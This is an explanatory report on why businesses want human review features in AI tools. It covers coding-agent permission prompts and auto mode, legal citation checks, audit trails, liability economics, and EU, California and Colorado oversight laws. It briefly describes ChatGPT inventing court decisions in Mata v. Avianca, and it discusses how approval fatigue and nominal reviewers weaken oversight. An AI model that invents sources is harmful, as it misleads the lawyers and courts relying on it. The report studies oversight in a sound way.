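# Business and professional demand for human review features in AI tools

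## Review features and who wants them

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to write software, draft legal filings, assess loan applications and answer customers. These tools make mistakes, and many have review features. A review feature is any part of an AI tool that lets a person approve an action, check an output or reconstruct what happened. Examples include a dialog box for approving a command and a log that an auditor opens two years later.

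Regulators and researchers usually speak of human oversight, which is a broader idea than review features. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they call it effective only if harm becomes less likely or less severe. A review feature is a tool for that activity. Much of the difficulty of the subject is that a company can buy the tool without ever carrying out the oversight.

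Vendors have a commercial reason to remove review features, because they gain when users get more done with fewer interruptions. But business buyers may have to answer to courts, regulators and clients for what the tool produces, so they have reason to ask for these features and perhaps to pay for them.

### Approval, verification and records

The most useful way to group review features is by when they act: before an action, after an output exists but before anyone relies on it, or after the event.

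Coding agents are the standard example of approval before an action. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval for every file write and shell command through a permission prompt, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. If the developer refuses, the command never runs and there is nothing to repair. But the developer has to judge the command before seeing its effects. *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some platforms let the reviewer do more than approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can hand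 control back to a person, who changes the details of the action or adds context before the agent continues.

Verification happens after the output is finished but before anyone relies on it. In law, the main case is citation verification, which means checking that a cited source exists, says what the filing claims and is still valid law. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a submission citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged them, they submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. A search of a full legal database would have found none of the six decisions. Courts have begun to require this step in their rules. UNC Law Library's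 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new American rule that requires verification that the authorities a filing relies on "exist and are accurately cited". Automated review, in which another model or program does the checking in place of a person, can cover part of this work. It is well suited to finding out whether a case exists, but whether the case supports the argument is harder to settle without reading it.

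An audit trail is a stored record of what an AI tool did, on whose instruction, and who approved it. It serves people who need to examine a decision after it was made. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, an employee agrees, and the applicant complains four months later. The bank then needs to know which data the software used, what it recommended, who made the decision and why. The tool's design affects how useful the record is. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system for assessing credit risk, leaves the lending decision to a person and keeps the model's prediction, the bank's policy documents and the explanation separate, so that a reviewer can inspect each one. An audit trail allows someone to correct a decision later, though it doesn't help the applicant on the day of the refusal. It can also expose faults that no single file would show, such as a model that treats one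 group of applicants worse across thousands of decisions.

These features overlap. A permission prompt that stores the answer also creates a record. Sign-off, in which a named person formally accepts responsibility for an output, usually combines verification with a record. People also mix the methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result after it finishes.

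### Why vendors have reason to remove them

A prompt stops the work until somebody answers it. Anthropic observed that a developer cannot start a large task and walk away if every file write and command triggers a prompt. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some users respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses 290 incident reports about agents, describes people who accept the risk of letting an agent do anything rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

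In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which the agent acts without asking the user for approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, checks each step in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in organisations that had adopted the mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. That figure probably overstates the mode's effect, since developers who were already more productive may have switched sooner, and it does not measure the quality of the code. Product teams nonetheless use figures like this to guide their decisions. Vendors whose newest models can work for hours have another reason to favour auto-approval, because customers get little from such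 a model if it stops every minute.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers of agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from product quality. By those measures, a review step appears only as delay. They also cite early evidence that people may like a system less when its design discourages them from over-relying on it, so asking users may not correct the bias either.

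Besides the vendors' argument from convenience, Anthropic argues that prompts protect people less than they seem to, because users approve nearly all of them. It also says its classifier stops more dangerous commands than users do. If that is right, buyers who insist on prompts are choosing the weaker safeguard. But the supporting data come mostly from Anthropic, which still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

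The worry behind this argument is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can affect even the first output a person sees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A tool that lets users accept with one click but requires them to fill in a form to disagree therefore makes them more likely to accept.

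Rubber-stamping, or approving without examining, may have causes unrelated to psychology. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the Australian government's Robodebt scheme in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Fewer prompts or a better screen might relieve fatigue, but neither would have done much about those targets.

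### Buyer, user and affected person

The buyer of an AI tool pays for it, the user works with it, and the affected person lives with the results. A freelance programmer who runs an agent on a personal project is all three. In a business, they are often different people, and they want different things from the same review feature.

When a bank licenses a tool to assess loan applications, wrong decisions can lead to financial losses, regulatory penalties, reputational damage and breaches of fair-lending rules (*AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). The bank therefore has reason to pay for review as long as a check costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. But the bank also bought the tool to handle applications faster, and one of its risks is being accused of having no proper process. A log and a signature help to answer that accusation even if the person who signed did not review the decision.

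The user is the bank's analyst, who has a queue of files to clear. Having to write a reason for every decision slows this work. The analyst may also hesitate to overrule the software because, as the EDPS notes, operators fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct. But an analyst whose name goes on the decision has good reason to want the grounds for the recommendation on screen and enough time to read them. Without these, the analyst is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so, a position Gaube and colleagues warn about.

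The applicant is the affected person and wants a correct decision, an explanation and a way to contest a refusal. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision that significantly affects a person. But the applicant doesn't choose or pay for the tool, so their interests influence the vendor only indirectly, through the law or the bank's fear of complaints.

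A human check does not always favour the applicant, either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through a case in which the model rates an applicant as low risk, though with some uncertainty, and the human lender overrides it to refuse the loan. In an experiment reported by the EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Review that a bank pays for and its own staff carry out may mainly protect the bank.

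People within the same company can also disagree about review features. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a business whose engineers "hated babysitting approval prompts", but which thought skipping permissions outright was too dangerous from a security and legal standpoint. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and teams, it left the mode optional on its enterprise plan, a contract for organisations that adds administrator controls, logs and data terms. It promised administrators notice before any change, and they can switch the mode off for everyone. Anthropic evidently expected administrators to care more about the setting than individual users would. But it had already said that it planned to change the enterprise default too, so administrators got notice and control, with no guarantee that approval prompts would remain the default.

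### Three questions and the evidence for them

The idea that business demand will keep people checking AI output combines three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The first is that buyers want review features enough to pay for them or to turn down a tool that lacks them. The second is that this demand leads vendors to build the features, keep them and leave them switched on. The third is that people who use the features stop errors that would otherwise get through, which is usually measured by the catch rate, the share of harmful actions or errors that a reviewer stops. For example, a bank could demand and receive an excellent audit trail that nobody ever opens, and an automated check could improve safety even if no buyer asked for it.

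No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Laws and contracts show what someone has promised or must do, which may differ from what happens in practice.

Surveys record what people say they want and how they think they behave. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. Another question found that 33.6% admitted to having become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. Surveys of buyers have a similar weakness, since buyers can tell a pollster that human oversight is essential without committing to anything.

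Usage logs avoid that problem because they record behaviour, often on a very large scale, but they don't record the reasons for it. A high approval rate could come from careful developers whose agent mostly proposes safe commands, or from developers who click without reading.

An experiment can separate the two, because the researcher decides which items are dangerous and then counts how many get through. A research firm working for Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The setup was somewhat unrealistic, because the testers were not working on their own code and may have felt they had little to lose.

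Court records involve real clients and real penalties, but they show only the failures that somebody caught. Charlotin's database had 1,455 decisions involving AI-invented material by 17 May 2026, and Charlotin states that it does not track fake citations more widely. Growth in the count could reflect worse checking, wider use of AI or more suspicious judges. The database also leaves out false citations that lawyers check and delete before filing.

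## What the economics of liability predicts

Whether buyers will pay for review features depends largely on what they stand to lose when the AI makes a mistake. Economists who study accident law argue that whoever bears a loss will pay for precautions against it, up to the amount the precautions save.

### The standard argument

The argument grew out of articles that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase published in the 1960s. Before then, according to the essay *The Costs of Accidents*, the only economic question anyone asked about accidents was how best to compensate victims. Calabresi wanted rules that would keep down the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

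*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost 100. If the person who might cause it takes no care, it happens 15% of the time, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, so the cost of care plus the expected loss is 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because high care costs 3 more but reduces the expected loss by only 2.

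How much care people take depends on who pays for the harm. Someone who never has to pay takes no care. Under strict liability, people pay for all the harm they cause, so they take moderate care. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if their care fell below a standard set by the court. They still take moderate care if the court sets that standard correctly. Under negligence, though, spending 3 on care both makes an accident less likely and gives them a complete defence if one happens anyway. A company that pays someone to review AI output may be buying either of these benefits.

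### A rule for a single review

Suppose a company's AI agent proposes an action, and the company must decide whether an employee should check it first. Shavell's comparison then becomes a short rule. The review is worth its cost to the buyer if

p × d × s × L + b > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate, L is the loss if a harmful action goes through, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the buyer. Their product is the average loss that a review saves the buyer. The cost of one review is c, and b is the amount by which having a review on record lowers the buyer's expected liability, whether or not the reviewer catches anything.

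If an agent proposes one harmful action in every 1,000, and each harmful action would cost $5,000, a buyer who bears the whole loss faces an expected loss of $5 per action without review. A reviewer who earns $120 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each action costs $0.50 per action. With b set to zero for now, review pays only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of the harmful actions. Checking 1,000 actions takes a little over four hours and costs $500, and it gives the buyer one chance to prevent a $5,000 loss.

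| Case | Buyer's expected loss per action | Catch rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $5.00 | 10% |
| Buyer bears half the loss | $2.50 | 20% |
| Automated check first removes 90% of harmful actions | $0.50 | 100% |
| Same automated check, but L is $500,000 | $50.00 | 1% |
| Starting example, with b above $0.50 | $5.00 | None: review pays even at 0% |

The third case counts against the expectation that business demand will preserve human review. After the automated check, the company has to pay $5,000 for about 42 hours of reviewing to find one $5,000 error, so even a perfect reviewer only breaks even. If the company also bears only half the loss, it loses money on any human reviewer.

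The rule ignores the cost of stopping a safe action and treats the catch rate as fixed. Approval fatigue probably lowers the catch rate as prompts multiply, so a prompt about a trivial action costs more than $0.50 if it makes the reviewer less alert to the next serious one. The catch rate is also easy to overestimate, and a buyer who assumes that people catch nearly everything will find review worthwhile in almost every row of the table. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI agents before deployment, treats the success rate of review as something to measure or state as an assumption.

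### Where demand should appear

Demand for review should be highest where losses are large and fall on the buyer. Since the rule applies to each action separately, a rational buyer would let the agent edit drafts freely but require approval before it deletes customer records or sends a payment. So buyers should value control over which actions trigger a review more than the number of reviews.

The buyer of an AI tool may bear much less than the full harm its errors cause. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound applicant usually loses only the profit on one loan, so it has little reason to pay for human review.

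A buyer may also be unable to pay for the full loss. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, in which people treat any loss larger than their assets as if it equaled their assets. In the fourth case of the table, a firm worth $50,000 would treat the $500,000 loss as $50,000, so it would want review only if the catch rate exceeded 10%, whereas 1% would justify it for a richer firm. Small firms that let agents take dangerous actions therefore have weak demand for review, even though the possible harm is just as great.

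Employees usually have few assets compared with the damage they can do. Shavell uses this to explain why the law holds firms responsible for harm their employees cause. The firm's assets are then at stake, so it has reason to tell employees how careful to be. If it can't see how careful they are, it can only punish bad results, such as by demoting or dismissing them. An audit trail lets a company see at least part of an employee's care, which would give managers a reason to want logs and prompts that employees would prefer to switch off.

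Contracts can move the loss between buyer and vendor, and they currently matter a good deal in the European Union. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes claims easier to prove by adding presumptions about defects and causes and duties to disclose evidence. But the main duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027. The paper concludes that until then, if anything settles whether a promised human fallback is real, it will be contracts.

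Shavell's account of warranties suggests that such bargaining should work well when buyers judge the risk accurately. Businesses that buy commercial freezers know roughly how often freezers fail, so the warranty tends to divide the risk sensibly between maker and user. People who wrongly believe that an electric pencil sharpener can never throw off splinters will pay nothing for protection against them. Buyers of AI tools could be in either position. Their demand for human review depends on the error rate they believe in, and a few months without a visible mistake may persuade them that the rate is close to zero.

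Second, demand for review should shrink as models improve. If the error rate falls tenfold, the expected saving from each review also falls tenfold, while the reviewer's wages stay the same. Automated review also reduces the expected saving from human review. It may lower the human catch rate as well, if the errors the software misses are the ones people find hardest to see.

Two things could slow or reverse this decline. First, companies give better models more important work, and if the possible loss grows as fast as the error rate falls, review is worth as much as before. Second, longer tasks produce more to check. A reviewer who needs an hour to read a long draft costs $120, so the review must save at least that much on average. This should create demand for features that make checking cheaper, such as a link from each claim to its source, even among buyers who would not pay for more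 reviewing time.

### Paying for scrutiny or for a record

In the last case in the table, sign-off covers its cost even though it catches no errors. The theory predicts this for companies that behave sensibly, so it need not be a sign of cynicism.

Courts can observe some kinds of care and not others. In Shavell's example, a court may be able to find out how fast a driver was going, but it is unlikely to learn how often the driver usually looks in the rear-view mirror. A negligence rule therefore gives people a legal reason to take the kinds of care that courts can check and to neglect the rest. In AI review, the signature and time of approval are easy to establish afterwards, but how closely the reviewer read the output is much harder to prove.

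Uncertainty about what a court will believe adds to the effect. Shavell describes a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but also orders a redundant electrocardiogram as evidence, for fear that a court won't believe the doctor listened. In a numerical version, high care costs 2 more than the moderate care the law requires and reduces expected accident losses by only 1. But courts mistake moderate care for no care a third of the time and make that mistake about high care only 5% of the time. Including expected liability, moderate care costs 6.3 and high care 5.45, so people choose high care even though it is wasteful. Nearly all of the saving in liability comes from the lower chance of a mistaken verdict, which is the kind of benefit that b represents.

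Demand for scrutiny comes from the first term of the rule, and demand for a record comes from b. When buying a tool, a company that wants scrutiny would ask how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how much time they have for each file, while a company that wants a record would ask how long the vendor keeps the logs and whether its own lawyers can export them. Under strict liability, b should be close to zero, because the company pays no matter how careful it was, and only catching errors saves it money. A record becomes more valuable as courts or regulators ask more about procedure.

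A record can also hurt the company that keeps it. If the log shows that one employee approved 300 actions in ten minutes, the other side's lawyers will want it as evidence. Experiments can test whether jurors are more lenient towards a company that had a human reviewer, and the size of b depends on the answer.

Demand for effective review and demand for proof of approval would overlap more if records contained something an outsider could test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that rubber-stamping can satisfy any oversight that checks only whether someone approved the output, and proposes that every important decision on record should include the condition under which it would have gone the other way. For example, a reviewer learns little if an agent reports only that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. If the agent adds that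 the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, someone can check whether this is true. However, such records take longer to write and read, and a buyer who wants only proof of approval has no obvious reason to pay for them.

### Who takes the blame

The rule counts only the buyer's costs and benefits. When a record lowers the buyer's liability, the loss doesn't disappear, and some of it may fall on the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

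One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video, so some of the blame may have been fair. Elish argues that attention went to the driver and away from those who had designed the job.

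The operator doesn't always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. An employee who clicked "approve" on a harmful action is in a weaker position, because the log is evidence that they had a chance to stop it. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves open how closely legal liability follows them.

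A reviewer may also feel less responsible than the record implies. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one. Those left with a single action made better decisions, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed, and they did not hold the developer any more responsible. The participants were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake. Still, a prompt that offers only approval or refusal resembles the single-action condition, and a buyer who relies on it for accountability may get a named reviewer who feels little responsibility for the decision.

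Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An organisation can avoid the first type of restriction by adding a person with almost nothing to do, which in the terms of the rule gives it a large b for a catch rate near zero. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green concludes from the research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably do the checking these policies depend on.

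Worse, in Green's view, having a human involved makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts responsibility to frontline workers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed the officers, for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

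Green writes about government but thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. It probably applies best to businesses whose customers or employees bear the losses. A company that would lose $500,000 of its own money has more reason than an agency that can blame an officer to find out whether its reviewers catch anything.

### Whether liable reviewers demand better tools

Defenders of liability can answer both critics from Calabresi's own work. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, it should fall on whoever can most easily use the market to get that party to act. On this view, a named reviewer can be held liable even if others are better placed to prevent an error, as long as the reviewer can put pressure on them. A lawyer who may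 be fined for a false citation has good reason to insist on a tool that links every citation to its source.

The argument depends on the reviewer's power to refuse. A partner in a law firm can choose the software, take more time or decline to sign, but the bank analyst with a queue of files usually cannot. Making the analyst liable would mostly produce the crumple zone that Elish describes. Liability that falls on the bank is more likely to improve the tool, because the bank negotiates with the vendor and can set the analyst's workload.

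A vendor can correct a fault once for all its customers, while customers who rely on review must each catch it separately. The vendor is therefore often the cheapest cost avoider, and liability may belong with it even when the buyer is powerful. Buyers who bear the loss can press the vendor to fix faults if they are large enough to negotiate terms or can easily switch to a competitor. Otherwise, they may settle for protection they can arrange themselves, such as having a person sign off on the output, which is cheaper to arrange than a better model.

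## Laws that require a human to oversee AI decisions

Buyers who find human review too expensive can usually go without it and accept the risk, unless a law requires it. If the law forbids a bank to use a credit-scoring tool that has no override control, the bank needs the control even if it never catches an error. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way, requiring companies to build and use certain systems so that people can oversee them. Data protection law in the EU and California instead imposes duties on companies when their software makes decisions without a person. A company can avoid those duties by having a person take part in the decision, so it may not need a tool built for human control.

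### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These are mainly tools for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Coding agents and contract-drafting programs normally fall outside these categories, so the duties create no demand for review features in much of the software that businesses buy.

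For systems on the list, *Article 14* requires the vendor to design the product so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, consolidated text). *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Article 26* requires the buyer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs (European Commission website).

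| Duty | Feature that would help to meet it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies (Art. 14) | Documentation and a monitoring dashboard |
| Stay aware of automation bias (Art. 14) | Warnings on screen and training material |
| Interpret the output correctly (Art. 14) | A display of the main factors behind a score |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output (Art. 14) | An override control and a way to reopen a case |
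| Interrupt the system safely (Art. 14) | A stop button |
| Record events automatically (Art. 12) | An event log |
| Assign overseers who have authority (Art. 26) | Reviewer accounts with their own permissions |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Art. 26) | Storage and export settings |

Apart from the log and the stop button, most of the features in the right-hand column are inferred from the law. Article 14 allows a vendor to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. A vendor could therefore provide a page of instructions in place of some of these features.

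Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Overseers must be able to reverse an output, and a tool that automatically refused loan applicants but let an analyst reopen any file could probably meet that standard. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

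Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone tracks results over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. A buyer could satisfy much of Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act through systemic oversight. The Act is therefore better evidence of demand for logs, dashboards and override controls than for permission prompts.

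Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions by name. The vendor must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But awareness may not change what overseers do, and a vendor could make them aware with one line of text on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of responsibility between vendor and buyer does not match the causes of the bias. The vendor controls how prominently the recommendation appears but not how many files an analyst must clear in a day, which the buyer decides. Article 26 requires the buyer to give overseers the "necessary support", which might include enough time, but it sets no minimum.

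### The postponement and its effect on buyers

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards for demonstrating compliance were late and many national authorities were not ready.

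Buyers may not postpone purchases for the full 16 months of the delay. A bank that signs a three-year licence in January 2027 could be subject to the new duties for 25 of the 36 months, so it has reason to ask for an override control and exportable logs now, while a bank with an annual subscription can wait.

An exemption for older systems weakens the incentive for both vendors and their customers. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the deadline, the high-risk duties do not apply to it unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private companies for years without either the vendor or its customers taking on the duties. However, many vendors replace the underlying model several times a year, and a new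 model may count as a significant change. The exemption could also discourage vendors from adding review features to an old product, if the addition counted as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The same amendment softened a duty that applies well beyond high-risk systems. Companies that provide or use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding. The separate requirement to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

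There is little evidence about whether buyers slowed down. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), advised companies not to let the extra time slow their preparations. Monitaur, which sells software for governing AI, told insurers that the delay "isn't a reprieve" and described it as a 16-month runway. Both have services to sell, and neither statement is evidence of what customers did. The amendment itself is slightly better evidence. It cites a compliance burden that was already heavier than expected, so some companies had evidently begun to prepare before the duties applied. But this doesn't show that they bought review features, or that they kept buying them after July 2026. Purchase records from before and after the amendment would be much better evidence.

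### When adding a person removes the duty

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the postponement did not change it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

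A lender can involve a person before the decision is made, so that Article 22 does not apply, or it can automate the decision and have a person review it if the applicant objects. Reviewing only the objections is likely to be cheaper, but the lender must then meet the other conditions of Article 22. A company that wants to avoid those conditions has a reason to involve a person before the decision.

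The word "solely" sets no minimum for what this person does, a weakness that Green found in many such policies. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and pays reviewers $120 an hour. Spending fifteen seconds on each application costs $50,000 a year, while spending ten minutes costs $2 million. If a law depends only on whether a person took part, the lender gets the same legal benefit either way. It recovers the extra $1.95 million only if the longer reviews prevent errors that would have cost it at least that much, and many of the errors they prevent harm applicants instead of the lender.

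The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under them, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it declined to disclose the details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view,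 nobody would have owed her the protection of Article 22, since the lender could say its staff had decided and SCHUFA could say the lender had.

After SCHUFA, having a bank employee make the final decision does not settle whether the decision counts as automated. How often the employee departs from the score becomes relevant evidence, so a bank that wants to show independent judgment needs a tool that records overrides and the reasons for them. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it did not set a rate of agreement above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A reviewer may also have good reasons to agree with an accurate score almost every time.

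According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's privacy regulations do not count a system as automated decision-making technology if its outputs receive meaningful human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test avoids duties to notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked and, in many cases, offer an opt-out. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

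These definitions make it riskier to use a nominal reviewer, but businesses still have an incentive to do so. A business usually decides for itself whether its review is meaningful, long before a regulator checks. Authority and training are easier to document than careful analysis, so a company that wants the exemption at the lowest cost will probably concentrate on those.

### Colorado's different test

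Colorado's current law works differently from California's. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI act, which included a duty of reasonable care, before the act's main duties took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants.

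Adding a human reviewer does not automatically take a decision outside Colorado's law. ZwillGen suggests that a company might argue for exclusion if a person reviews every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgment. But the company has no good argument if the reviewer simply follows the score, because the score still influences the decision. Colorado's law is therefore harder to avoid through nominal human approval than a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means.

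The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, also gives examples in which notice is still required after human review. In one, an automated system recommends against promoting a software developer and two people review the recommendation. The employer must still tell the developer about the system's role and the main reasons for the refusal. In another, a school has an employee verify a scholarship decision and must still send the notice.

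Vendors may also be able to avoid the act by changing how their products work. It does not cover tools that summarise or organise information for human review, unless they produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A vendor of hiring software could therefore replace its ranking with summaries of the applications. That might encourage recruiters to read more carefully, but it might also hide the software's influence, since a summary that leaves out someone's best work can hurt them as much as a low rank. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, regulators asked the public to choose between two tests for which tools the law covers, and the choice could decide whether it applies to some of the most common recruiting tools.

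Where the law applies, it creates demand for human review after adverse decisions. A person who receives one can ask for meaningful human review, and the company must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A useful product would therefore let the reviewer open the original application as well as the score. But a company could argue that reviewing a small loan costs too much to be "commercially reasonable", and the number of reviews will depend on how many people ask.

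The law also gives buyers a reason to press vendors on human review and explanations. Vendors must supply instructions for human review where it applies, and under the draft rules a buyer fails its disclosure duty if it cannot explain how the tool influenced a decision. A lender therefore needs a tool that identifies the main factors behind each refusal, however well its own staff perform. Contracts can't shift all of the buyer's risk to the vendor, because the act voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

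The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must adopt the final rules by the same date, so vendors have little time to build anything the final version adds.

### Proving that a review took place

A legal duty to review AI decisions is not evidence that anyone carries out the review. Neither Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the AI Act nor Colorado's definition of meaningful human review sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give a trained analyst full authority to override a credit-scoring tool but assign too many files to review carefully, such as 400 a day.

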